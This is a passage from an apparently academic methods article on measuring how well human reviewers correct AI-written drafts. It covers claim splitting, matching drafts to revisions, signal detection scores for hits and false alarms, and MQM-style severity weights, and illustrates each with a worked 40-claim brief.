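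For factual text, claims are usually the best unit to score, but it isn't obvious how small they should be. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If researchers score this as one claim, a wrong year makes all of it wrong. If they split it into very short facts, "France has a population of 64.5 million" loses the year and the exclusion that a checker needs. TriQua keeps the statement together for checking but scores its core and each qualifier separately, so a wrong year leaves it with two points out of three.

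Liu and colleagues compared their method with two others on 157 AI-written biographies. With their main model, its scores differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.085 and 0.090 for the other two. The advantage is small, and the human scores were based on very short facts, which favours a method that divides claims finely.

Large units can also make a draft look better than it is. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that an AI checker sometimes approved a statement with several parts after finding evidence for only some of them. A hurried human checker could do the same with a long sentence.

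*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that different methods of splitting the same biographies into claims produced different numbers of claims and different accuracy scores. Occasional mistakes in applying one method may matter less. *VetScore* (2026) reports a manual check of 120 passages of veterinary advice that found splitting problems in 11. Correcting them changed the scores of the affected passages by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 across all 120. Researchers should therefore choose one splitting method before anyone edits the draft and use the same list of units for every reviewer.

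### Matching the draft to the final version

Once people start editing, units no longer line up by position. In *ArgRewrite V.2* (2022), annotators of revised essays match each old sentence to one or more new ones, match several old sentences to one new one, or mark a sentence as added or deleted. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026) gives the example of a three-sentence passage about the Mariinsky Theatre that became four sentences when an editor split the second in two. An algorithm finds the split by comparing every old sentence with every new one, then marks the words that changed so that someone can label the purpose of each edit.

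Software makes mistakes both when it matches a draft to its revision and when it labels the purpose of each edit. In a manual check of *CASIMIR* (2024), a collection of revised scientific papers, automatic matching was right about 90% of the time, although the matching tool's developers had reported 99%. Automatic labels were right about 81% of the time. If a reviewer changes only one sound claim in ten, errors of this size could easily distort the result, so a study with few drafts should check the matches by hand.

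Merged sentences are easier to score if researchers keep the original list of claims and look for each one in the final text. Suppose a reviewer combines "Sales rose 4% in March" and "The rise came from online orders" into one sentence. If both claims are still there, neither counts as changed. If the new sentence leaves out the online orders, the reviewer has dropped a correct claim. Researchers should record such deletions separately from other changes, because the reviewer may have cut the claim to save space without thinking it was wrong.

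Deleting a wrong claim counts as a hit because the reviewer changed a flawed unit. It is also a repair only if the brief does not need the claim, since deleting a needed claim replaces an error with an omission.

Researchers also need to decide where one change ends and another begins. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which analyses how clinicians edit AI-written medical notes, defines an atomic edit as the smallest textual change made for a single reason. A doctor who corrects a dose and then updates it in the summary has made one atomic edit but changed two claims. Counting edits is better for measuring how many decisions the doctor made, while counting claims is better for measuring how correct the note became.

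Many edits are not meant to correct errors. *Confident but Wrong* (2026) classified the main human edit in each of 200 corrected machine translations and found that 41% were stylistic, such as a preferred synonym or a change of register. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people editing AI-written text to match their own style changed "cozy" to "comfortable" and "assistance" to "help". A study that counted such changes as false alarms would underestimate how well careful writers judge accuracy.

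The annotation guidelines in *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (2022) suggest a way to separate style from substance, which is to check whether an edit adds information that a reader could not have inferred from the original. For drafts, researchers can check whether one version could be true and the other false. A reviewer who replaces "Sales rose 4%" with "Sales went up by 4%" has not changed the claim in substance, because the two sentences are either both true or both false.

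### A worked example

Suppose a reviewer edits the brief with 40 claims. The reviewer changes seven of the ten wrong claims, correcting six and replacing the seventh with another wrong figure. The reviewer also changes the substance of three of the 30 sound claims. One becomes wrong, and the other two now make different statements that are also true.

| Claim in the draft | What the reviewer did | Number of claims | Right in the final brief |
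|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Repaired it | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Changed it, but left it wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Left it alone | 3 | 0 |
| Sound | Changed it and kept it right | 2 | 2 |
| Sound | Changed it and made it wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Sound | Left it alone | 27 | 27 |
| **Total** | | **40** | **35** |

The final brief has five errors instead of ten, so correctness rises from 75% to 87.5%. Someone who fixed five wrong claims and changed nothing else would get the same score, and so would someone who fixed all ten but introduced errors into five correct claims. The first person needs help finding errors, and the second needs to stop changing correct claims.

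The table also gives several rates that can't be calculated from the total. The reviewer had hits on 70% of the wrong claims and repaired 60% of them. Six of the seven hits (86%) led to a repair. False alarms affected 10% of the sound claims, but only one of the three false alarms created an error. Signal detection theory can use the hit and false-alarm rates to separate how well the reviewer tells wrong claims from sound ones (sensitivity, d′) from how much evidence the reviewer needs before changing anything (the criterion, c).

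The five residual errors have different causes too. The reviewer missed three of the AI's errors, noticed another but failed to correct it, and introduced the fifth. Only the three missed errors are clear cases of overreliance. Software that flags doubtful claims might have helped the reviewer catch those three, but the reviewer needed a reliable source for the fourth and should have left the fifth claim alone.

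The count treats all five errors as equally serious. If one error gives the wrong total budget and the other four get meeting dates slightly wrong, researchers need severity weights to show the difference.

### Omissions and linked errors

A draft can also fail by leaving something out. Liu and colleagues note that scores based only on the share of correct claims reward short answers. If the reviewer deleted all ten wrong claims, the brief would score 100% on its remaining 30 claims, even if the reader needed the missing information.

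To detect omissions, researchers need a list of what a complete version should contain. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), three people independently wrote ideal answers to questions from employees and then settled their differences. Raters used the agreed answers to judge whether participants' responses were accurate and whether they lacked key information.

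*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) combines errors and omissions in one score. It compares an AI-written reply to a patient with the reply a clinician wrote, and counts the matching content, the content to delete and the content to add:

$$\text{edit-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{matches}}{2 \times \text{matches} + \text{deletions} + \text{additions}}$$

Suppose the ideal brief has 40 claims, including correct versions of the 10 that the draft got wrong. The original draft has 30 matches and needs 10 deletions and 10 additions, so it scores 75%. Deleting the wrong claims raises the score to 86%, because the draft then has no errors but still lacks 10 claims. The formula weights additions and deletions equally, though adding a missing fact often takes longer than deleting a false one.

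Researchers should write the list of required content before they see the reviewers' work. Otherwise they could count almost anything a reviewer adds as filling a gap. Liu and colleagues leave omissions out of their score because choosing reference facts adds a subjective judgement. That is reasonable for testing a chatbot's accuracy, but a study of drafts that did the same would give no credit to a reviewer who noticed a missing safety warning.

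Errors can also depend on one another. Suppose the three wrong claims that the reviewer missed all repeat one incorrect population figure. The ten wrong claims then come from eight separate mistakes, seven of which the reviewer noticed. The hit rate is 70% by claims and 88% by mistakes. The rate by claims better describes the brief that readers receive, and the rate by mistakes better describes what the reviewer noticed. A statistical analysis should not treat the three misses as independent evidence of carelessness.

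Sometimes every claim is true but the text is still false. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph that combines facts about different people named Dick Hanley. A common scoring method checks each fact separately and gives the paragraph 100%, although the person it describes never existed. Researchers can catch such cases by also scoring the links between claims, such as whether they concern the same person or whether a conclusion follows from the figures before it.

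Reviewers can create contradictions when fixing a draft. Ashktorab and colleagues found that some participants copied a false AI answer and added the correct one after it. One response said that employees could use the company credit card for a personal hotel booking, then told them to use their own card. Checking only for the correct information would give this response full marks, while unit scoring would also record the false claim.

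### When raters disagree

Experts often disagree about what needs changing. In *Towards Automated Document Revision* (2022), editors independently revised 64 academic papers. Agreement on where to edit was about 0.3, but when editors changed the same passage, agreement on the type of edit was about 0.8. Much of the disagreement probably concerned style or organisation, since the papers had already been proofread. The low agreement on where to edit still suggests that one expert's edits are a poor answer key. Researchers will get more consistent labels if they show several raters the same list of claims and ask whether the evidence supports each one.

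For ordinal labels, such as "minor error" and "serious error", *Beyond correlation* (2024) recommends agreement measures that penalise disagreements between neighbouring grades less than those between distant ones. One version of Krippendorff's alpha does this.

Raters will still disagree about some claims after discussion. Suppose they disagree about two of the ten claims counted as wrong in the brief, and the reviewer changed both in substance. If both claims are counted as sound instead, the reviewer's hit rate falls from 70% to 62.5% (five of eight), and the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 15.6% (five of 32). Reporting the rates both ways shows whether a conclusion about the reviewer depends on the disputed claims.

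### What edit distance and similarity measure

Software can compare a draft with its final version without anyone checking the facts. Edit distance counts the changes, while similarity measures compare features such as vocabulary or meaning. All of these measure uptake, which is how much of the draft reached the final version. Whether that uptake was appropriate depends on which parts of the draft were right. Someone who corrects all ten errors in the brief could have the same edit distance as someone who replaces ten true claims with false ones.

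Even uptake is hard to measure. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) describes a business form that a professional completed from an AI draft. The completed form shared 26% of its ten-word sequences with the blank form, because both contained the same questions and instructions. With this shared material removed, 20.5% of the person's answers overlapped with the AI's, but 7.9% of the AI's text survived. The figures differ because the first is a share of the final text and the second is a share of the draft. The professional kept none of the AI's pricing answers, but this was not underreliance, because the AI had left placeholders there for a person to fill in.

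Reliance measured by counting sentences also depends on the denominator. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), experts turned an AI draft into a longer report on climate science. Most of the AI's sentences had a counterpart in the final report, but most sentences in the final report had no counterpart in the draft. The experts therefore kept most of the AI's work if the denominator is the draft's sentences, but wrote most of the report themselves if it is the report's sentences.

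Copy-button presses don't reliably show whether people used an AI's suggestion. Ashktorab and colleagues compared these presses with human raters' judgements of whether each of 272 responses used the suggestion. Participants had not pressed the button for 45 of the 142 responses that raters thought had used it. In another 10 cases, participants pressed the button but the final response showed no sign of the suggestion.

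Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, tried to separate the AI's influence from similarity that would have arisen anyway. They recruited 54 people online and excluded seven for using outside tools. The remaining 47 read a short story by O. Henry and completed two tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without. In the analytical task, participants wrote about whether a character had been wise to wait for an old friend, and those given a suggestion saw a complete answer. In the creative task, they wrote the final scene from another character's point of view, and those given a suggestion saw an outline.

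Welzel and Vincent compared every response with the AI suggestion for that task, including responses by people who had never seen the suggestion. Those people's responses provide a baseline for how similar two texts about the same story are likely to be. The comparison used four measures, covering vocabulary, grammatical structure, meaning and sentiment (whether the tone was positive, negative or neutral).

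| Similarity to the AI suggestion | Suggestion not shown | Suggestion shown | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| Structure | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 | 0.086 |
| Sentiment | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.004 |

The baseline matters most when measuring similarity of meaning. Participants who saw the AI's suggestion scored 0.676, but those who had not seen it scored 0.642, so a high score alone doesn't show that people took most of their ideas from the AI. The effects were clearest in the analytical task, where vocabulary similarity rose from 0.104 to 0.128 and sentiment similarity from 0.070 to 0.147. In the creative task, only sentiment similarity rose significantly. The format of the suggestion or the type of task may explain this difference, because the two always varied together. Welzel and Vincent describe their statistical tests as exploratory.

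Participants described influence that the wording may not show, since someone can borrow an entire argument and express it in different words. Of the 47 participants, 37 said they had used the suggestion. Of those 37, 22 mentioned taking direction from it, while only 10 mentioned wording or paraphrase.

The vocabulary measure also ignores digits, which limits its use for factual drafts. It divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either, and counts only sequences of letters and apostrophes as words. It would therefore treat "Sales rose 12%" and "Sales rose 1.2%" as identical. This hardly matters for essays about a short story, but in a sales report the measure would miss the correction.

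The experiment can't show whether participants relied on the AI too much. Welzel and Vincent had checked the suggestions and ruled out misleading content, so participants had no planted mistakes to accept or reject. They call what they measured "adoption" and reserve "overreliance" for adoption that has been shown to do harm.

When researchers know which claims are wrong, they can calculate uptake separately for sound and wrong claims. The reviewer of the 40-claim brief left 75% of its claims unchanged, including 27 of the 30 sound claims and three of the ten wrong ones. Someone who changed ten claims at random would also leave 75% unchanged, but would on average leave seven or eight of the wrong ones.

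## Scoring repairs with signal detection theory

The reviewer of the 40-claim brief changed seven of its ten wrong claims and three of its 30 sound ones. Neither rate means much on its own, because a reviewer could change every wrong claim by rewriting the whole brief, or leave every sound claim alone by never opening it. Signal detection theory uses both rates to calculate separate scores for sensitivity and the criterion.

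### Evidence and a threshold

Psychologists first used the theory to study the senses, for example to test whether a listener can hear a faint tone in noise. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, apply it to judging from a scowl whether someone is angry. Angry people tend to scowl more, but people also scowl when they concentrate, so no degree of scowling separates the two groups perfectly. An observer has to choose a threshold, the degree of scowling above which they judge someone angry. With a low threshold, they identify nearly all the angry people but also misjudge many who are only concentrating.

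In a draft, the signal is a flawed unit, and the evidence is how wrong each unit looks to the reviewer. Some wrong figures look plausible and some correct ones look odd, so the evidence for flawed and correct units overlaps here too. If the reviewer changes every unit that looks wrong enough, each unit has one of four outcomes, shown below with the counts for the brief.

| Claim in the draft | Reviewer changes it | Reviewer leaves it |
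|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Hit (7) | Miss (3) |
| Sound | False alarm (3) | Correct rejection (27) |

The hit rate $H$ is 7/10, or 0.70, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is 3/30, or 0.10. Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) follow from these:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into the point on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has that proportion of the area to its left. For example, $z(0.50) = 0$, $z(0.84) \approx 1$, and $z(0.16) \approx -1$.

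Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between how wrong flawed and sound units look on average. At a d′ of 0, the reviewer changes both kinds at the same rate. The criterion (c) is the reviewer's threshold for making a change, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means the reviewer needs fairly strong evidence before changing anything. Other researchers may use the opposite sign. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for instance, treats accepting advice as the positive response, so a negative c there describes someone who accepts readily.

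For the brief, $z(0.70)$ is 0.52 and $z(0.10)$ is −1.28, which gives a d′ of about 1.81 and a c of about 0.38. Someone who changed ten claims at random would average a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.25, which gives a d′ of 0 and a c of 0.67.

The formulas break down if a reviewer catches every error or never changes a sound unit, because $z(1)$ and $z(0)$ are infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) writes out as follows:

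$$H^* = \frac{\text{hits} + 0.5}{\text{flawed units} + 1} \qquad F^* = \frac{\text{false alarms} + 0.5}{\text{sound units} + 1}$$

For the brief, the corrected rates are 7.5/11 and 3.5/31, which change d′ to about 1.68 and c to about 0.37. Researchers should apply the correction to every reviewer in a study, not only to those with extreme rates, or the scores won't be comparable.

That experiment asked people whether their teammates were humans or AIs, and also let them answer "not sure". The researchers reported those answers but left them out of d′. Reviewers of drafts do something similar when they write "please check" beside a claim. A study needs a rule for such comments before it starts, because counting them as flags raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

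### Detection and repair

Only six of the reviewer's seven hits were repairs, but all seven raise d′ equally. Suppose a second reviewer changes the same ten claims but repairs only three of the wrong ones. Both reviewers have a d′ of 1.81, but the first reviewer's brief ends up with five errors and the second's with eight. A study should therefore also report at least the share of flawed units repaired (60% for the first reviewer and 30% for the second) and the number of errors introduced into sound units (one each).

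Kang, Baek and colleagues (2026) made this distinction in a study of office chairs, *A dynamic backrest may help accommodate trunk movement*. To simulate office work, they had 20 adults compare a story with a copy containing altered words and correct the copy. They treated each word as a unit. Their basic hit rate counted altered words that participants corrected, but for d′ and c they also counted altered words that participants changed to something else wrong. This fits the theory because a failed correction still shows that the participant noticed the error.

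Participants did the task both on one screen and across two computers and a phone. With several devices, they read more slowly (94 words a minute instead of 120) and made fewer correct repairs per minute (1.17 instead of 1.39). Sensitivity didn't differ significantly, but the criterion fell from 1.69 to 1.60, so participants needed slightly less evidence to make a change. Kang and colleagues tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so this difference may be due to chance. The task was easier than reviewing an AI draft in one important way, because participants could always see the correct text.

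A hit can also be accidental. A reviewer who cuts a paragraph to save space may remove a wrong claim without noticing it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Beyond Accuracy*, where five AI models reviewed restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. They recorded a "right-reason hit" when a model rejected a bad recommendation and named the requirement it broke, which happened in 98% of hits. Human reviewers could give a short reason for each change, but having to explain every edit might make them edit less.

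### The best criterion

A criterion of 0.38 is neither good nor bad in itself. The best threshold depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula, which for a draft with a share $p$ of flawed units becomes:

$$\beta^* = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of changing a sound unit}}{\text{gain from changing a flawed unit}} \qquad c^* = \frac{\ln \beta^*}{d'}$$

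The reviewer should act only when the evidence is at least $\beta^*$ times as likely for a flawed unit as for a sound one. Dividing the logarithm of $\beta^*$ by d′ converts this threshold to the same scale as c.

Suppose each change takes three minutes and each error left in the final brief counts as a loss of 30 minutes. The reviewer's changes to sound claims introduced an error a third of the time, so each loses 3 + 30/3 = 13 minutes on average. Changes to wrong claims succeeded six times out of seven, so each gains about 30 × 6/7 − 3 = 22.7 minutes on average. With a quarter of the claims wrong, $\beta^*$ is 3 × 13/22.7, or about 1.72, and the best criterion is 0.30, close to the reviewer's 0.38. Most of the loss came from limited sensitivity, and urging this reviewer to change more would hardly help.

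The best criterion also depends on how well people edit. If the reviewer never damaged a sound claim, changing one would waste only three minutes, and the best criterion would fall to −0.51. The reviewer should then change about nine of the ten wrong claims and a third of the sound ones. Anyone who counted only false alarms would see a lot of needless editing.

The best criterion is higher when errors are rarer. If 5% of claims were wrong and the costs stayed the same, it would be 1.32, and even this reviewer would miss about two-thirds of the errors at that setting.

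The calculation assumes that the reviewer must decide using only the evidence already at hand. But someone who doubts a figure can look it up, which improves sensitivity but takes more time. People may also fail to adopt the best threshold even when they could. In Douer and Meyer's experiments, participants who were poor at a classification task relied too little on a system that was much better at it.

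### Insensitive and cautious reviewers

Suppose two people each review ten briefs like this one, with 100 wrong claims and 300 sound ones in total. Each changes 43 claims, so they would score the same on a measure of editing volume.

| Reviewer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Best c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | 3 | 2.07 | 1.29 | 0.26 |
| Insensitive | 20 | 23 | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.92 |

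The last column uses the same costs and success rates for edits as before. The cautious reviewer can tell wrong claims from sound ones quite well but acts only when nearly certain. Lowering this reviewer's criterion to 0.26 would add 38 hits and 26 false alarms, and leave about 24 fewer errors in the briefs. For the insensitive reviewer, adopting the same criterion would add 31 hits and 64 false alarms. That would remove only about five errors, and the 95 extra changes would take more time than removing those errors is worth.

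The insensitive reviewer's threshold is already near the best for someone who sees so little difference between correct and incorrect claims. This person needs better access to sources, more knowledge of the subject or a tool that points to doubtful figures. The cautious reviewer needs to hear how many errors such briefs usually contain, or that nobody will object to an unnecessary correction.

There is some evidence that information about error rates can move a threshold. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* reports two experiments in which people tried to detect barely perceptible touch stimuli. When the researchers told them that a stimulus was more likely, their criterion fell by 0.21. The experiments did not test whether people checking facts would respond as much.

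The way software presents its output can also shift the criterion without changing sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of words contained a given theme. Some had no help, some explored the evidence with an AI that gave no verdict, and others received recommendations that were right 70% of the time. Compared with people who had no help, those who received recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present (c was lower by 0.19 to 0.34), but neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly. The signal was the theme, not an error by the AI, so the result doesn't show that the recommendations made people miss more AI errors.

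Benk and Miller also found that people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but not a different criterion. They conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the shift as novices. That doesn't quite follow, since experts and novices could have the same criterion on average and still respond differently to a recommendation.

### Advice shown in parts

People who struggle to judge a whole output might do better if they could see how its parts were assessed. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right for 75% of the cars. Half the participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, and the other half also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical specifications.

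| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts too |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 41.9% | 35.8% |

Participants who saw the parts followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. With wrong advice as the signal and an override as the response, the pooled rates give a d′ of 0.31 without the parts and 0.30 with them, while c rises from 0.36 to 0.51. The display made people more reluctant to override the AI but no better at recognizing when it was wrong. Accuracy still rose by about two percentage points, though not significantly, because following an AI more often tends to raise accuracy when the AI is usually right.

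The effect came from cars on which the two partial verdicts agreed. For those cars, showing the verdicts reduced overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often in both cases, so agreement between the verdicts was not a reason to trust the advice more.

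Participants could only accept or reject a verdict, and the parts were separate assessments of one car rather than claims in a text. The result is still relevant to studies of drafts. Researchers have to split a draft into claims to score it, but if they also show reviewers a list of the claims with a tick beside each, they may change the behaviour they want to measure.

### The argument about human oversight

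Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, give a broader reason to separate the two scores. Laws and ethical guidelines call for human oversight to reduce risk when AI is used in high-risk settings, and Langer and colleagues argue that this works only if overseers detect errors reliably. Detection depends on both sensitivity and response bias, and features of the task, the system and the person can affect either one. An organisation that knows only that its overseers miss errors doesn't know which of these features to change.

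They extend the argument to unfair outputs, where someone has to choose a standard of fairness before any output can count as a signal. The same holds for drafts whose faults are partly matters of opinion. Researchers have to decide which arguments are weak before they can calculate a reviewer's hit rate for weak arguments.

In practice, organisations would therefore have to test their overseers. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast such tests with checklists, which might cover whether the overseer has had training or whether a stop button exists. A checklist is cheap, but an organisation could satisfy every item and still have overseers who catch nothing. Tests cost much more, and their results may not carry over from one workplace to another, so Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two.

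Detection is necessary for oversight but not sufficient. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) separate monitoring from intervention and point out that overseers need both the understanding to see when they should act and the power to do so. A reviewer who suspects that a budget figure is wrong but can't open the accounts may flag it without being able to correct it. The flag counts as a hit, but the error remains unrepaired, and more training in spotting errors wouldn't change that.

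In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. More than a third of the participants were students. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten cases to 0% in the last ten, and the participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Only 12.5% mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable.

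In the last ten cases, there were two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so the final 58% is also the share of wrong advice that physicians rejected, or the hit rate. There was no correct advice to reject, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated. It is therefore impossible to tell from these cases alone whether the physicians recognised bad advice or had become more willing to reject any advice. In the first ten cases, each physician saw only one piece of wrong advice, which is too little to estimate an individual hit rate.

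### When the assumptions fail

Signal detection theory assumes that each unit is a separate test of the reviewer, but claims in a draft often aren't separate, because several can repeat one mistake. If the three missed claims in the brief repeat one mistake, scoring each mistake once, rather than each claim that repeats it, raises d′ from 1.81 to 2.43 and lowers c from 0.38 to 0.07. The reviewer then appears nearly neutral instead of moderately cautious. Researchers should report both scores if their conclusion depends on which one they use.

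The number of sound units is just as much a matter of definition. Suppose the brief has 600 words, each wrong claim contains one wrong word, and each change to a sound claim alters one word. The reviewer then has seven hits among ten wrong words and three false alarms among 590 sound ones. Without any change in behaviour, d′ rises to 3.09 and c to 1.02. This is one reason the criterion in the proofreading study was so high, since participants corrected only about one word in 90. Scores are not comparable when researchers split drafts in different ways, for example into words rather than claims. Units that a reviewer didn't reach before running out of time shouldn't count as correct rejections.

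The formulas also assume that how wrong a unit looks varies as much among flawed units as among sound ones. It may vary more among flawed units, because some errors are glaring and others almost invisible. Suppose the standard deviation for flawed units is 1.5 times that for sound units, and the average for flawed units is two sound-unit standard deviations higher. A reviewer who changes 16% of sound units would then have a measured d′ of 1.67. If the same reviewer became more cautious and changed only 2% of them, the measured d′ would rise to 2.0 with no improvement in judgement.

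To check for this, researchers can ask reviewers to rate how likely each unit is to be wrong. They can then use the ratings to estimate hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds instead of one. They can also calculate how often a reviewer rates a randomly chosen flawed unit as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen sound one, a measure that doesn't require equal spreads.

Rates near 0% or 100% cause another problem. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, discuss why people who watch for rare events detect fewer of them as time passes. A loss of sensitivity should reduce hits and increase false alarms, whereas greater caution should reduce both. But when there are hardly any false alarms to begin with, they have little room to fall, and the two explanations become indistinguishable. Careful reviewers of good drafts are likely to produce such data.

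The experiment by Chen and colleagues had the opposite problem, because its AI reviewers caught over 99% of the bad recommendations across all conditions. In the model most affected, false alarms rose from 58% to 96% as the recommendations came with longer accounts of the checks supposedly behind them. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift in criterion, but the hit rate had no room to rise, so a loss of sensitivity is hard to rule out. A model that caught all 57 bad recommendations in both conditions would have a corrected d′ of 2.19 at the lower false-alarm rate and 0.67 at the higher one.

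### Combining reviewers and drafts

A single brief gives only imprecise estimates of a reviewer's d′ and c. With ten wrong claims and 30 sound ones, the approximate 95% interval is 0.8 to 2.8 for the d′ of 1.81, and about −0.1 to 0.9 for c. If the reviewer had the same rates over ten briefs, the interval for d′ would narrow to 1.5 to 2.1, provided that the claims were independent.

Adding up the counts from different reviewers can distort d′. Suppose two reviewers both have a d′ of 2, but one is ready to change almost anything (c of −1) and the other is very cautious (c of 1). Their average hit rate is 74% and their average false-alarm rate is 26%, which gives a pooled d′ of only 1.28.

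A multilevel model avoids this by analysing every decision and letting reviewers and units differ:

$$z\big(P(\text{change})\big) = (a + u_i) + (b + v_i) \times \text{flawed}_j + w_j$$

Here $\text{flawed}_j$ is 1 if unit $j$ is flawed and 0 if it is sound. $a$ and $b$ describe an average reviewer, $u_i$ and $v_i$ describe how reviewer $i$ differs from that average, and $w_j$ accounts for reviewers changing some units more often than others. The reviewer's d′ is $b + v_i$, and c is $-(a + u_i) - (b + v_i)/2$. With one reviewer and no differences between units, $a$ would be −1.28 and $b$ would be 1.81 for the 40-claim brief, the same result as before. With many reviewers, the model pulls estimates based on little data towards the group average, so one lucky catch doesn't give a reviewer a high estimated d′.

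To test whether a new interface improves sensitivity, researchers add the interface to the model and check whether its effect differs between flawed and sound units. Mishra and colleagues ran this test with a closely related logistic model. Showing the partial verdicts raised adherence, with no detectable difference in the effect between right and wrong advice (p = 0.91). The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

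Their main model, which predicted whether people made the right decision, also shows why units need their own term. Participants hardly differed once the model accounted for differences between cars, but the cars differed a lot. The odds of a right decision were about 2.5 times as high for a car one standard deviation easier than average. Recruiting more people doesn't average out these differences if they all review the same few errors. For the same reason, Chen and colleagues based their statistical tests on 19 separate tasks, although they had 4,551 judgements.

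Even with a good model, d′ is unreliable when a study has one draft with two errors. In the sales report, the analyst caught one of two flawed sentences and introduced an error into one of 38 sound ones, for a corrected d′ of 1.77. Catching the other error as well would have raised it to 2.74. A colleague who forwarded the report without reading it would still get a d′ of 1.26, because the log-linear correction adds the same half-count to two sentences as to 38, which raises the hit rate far more than the false-alarm rate. With so few errors, researchers should leave out individual d′ scores and report the counts, with intervals for the rates. "Found one of two errors, repaired it, and introduced one new error into 38 sound sentences" describes the analyst's review more accurately than 1.77.

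## Weighting the errors that remain

A count of errors found and missed, like the one for the sales report, doesn't show how much each error matters. Suppose nine of the ten wrong claims in the 40-claim brief give a meeting date that is off by a day, and the tenth gives the wrong total budget. Two reviewers each fix five errors and introduce none. One fixes the budget and four dates, while the other fixes five dates. Both briefs are then 87.5% correct, but the second still has the wrong budget, which could lead someone to overspend.

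With illustrative severity weights of 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, the first brief's five minor errors score 5. The second brief's four minor errors and one critical error score 29. The draft scores 34, so the first reviewer removed 85% of the weighted error and the second removed 15%.

Unweighted error counts can rise when a text improves. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Potential of Multimodal LLM with Knowledge-Intensive Multimodal ASR*, had AI models correct automatic transcripts of ten conference talks. Corrections by open-source models raised the word error rate in six of the talks, although human judges preferred the corrected transcripts. The rate gives "present" in place of "presents" the same weight as "birds" in place of BERT, a language model.

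### Defining the levels

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a 2014 framework for evaluating translations. Evaluators mark each error in a text and record its type and severity, and a formula converts these into a score. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) defines four levels of severity, which the table applies to the brief.

| Level | Effect | Example in the brief |
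|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None, because the change is a matter of preference | "Went up" where an editor would prefer "rose" |
| Minor | Limited effect on how usable, clear or reliable the text is | The date of a past meeting is one day out |
| Major | Serious effect on use or understanding, or an error in a prominent place | The brief reports a rise in a region's sales when they fell |
| Critical | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm | The total budget is twice the amount available |

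Raters can accept these definitions and still disagree about how to rate a meeting date that is wrong by a month, so each level needs several worked examples. Raters also need practice. In their text recognition paper *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, Nguyen and Zang (2026) required readers to study examples and answer at least four of five test questions correctly before starting.

Raters should not know who made an error or whether a reviewer caught it, since a missed error may look worse in hindsight. Researchers can have the draft's errors rated before anyone reviews it. After the review, they can have a second list rated that mixes the errors reviewers introduced with some of the original ones.

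Because the levels depend on consequences, raters also have to know what the text is for. *Preliminary Stage*, part of an MQM tutorial, warns that an error can be critical in one translation project and minor or neutral in another. Transius, a translation research centre at the University of Geneva, notes that punctuation usually matters little but can have a critical effect on meaning in a sensitive passage. In the brief, a wrong population figure may be a minor error if it is only background, but a critical one if a health agency will use it to order vaccines. If researchers don't know how readers will use a draft, they can have it rated for two or three plausible uses and report each result.

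### Choosing the weights

Lommel and colleagues give 0, 1, 5 and 25 as MQM's default weights for neutral, minor, major and critical errors. Users can choose other weights, but they should grow exponentially with severity. *LQM* (2026), a newer translation metric, still uses 1, 5 and 25.

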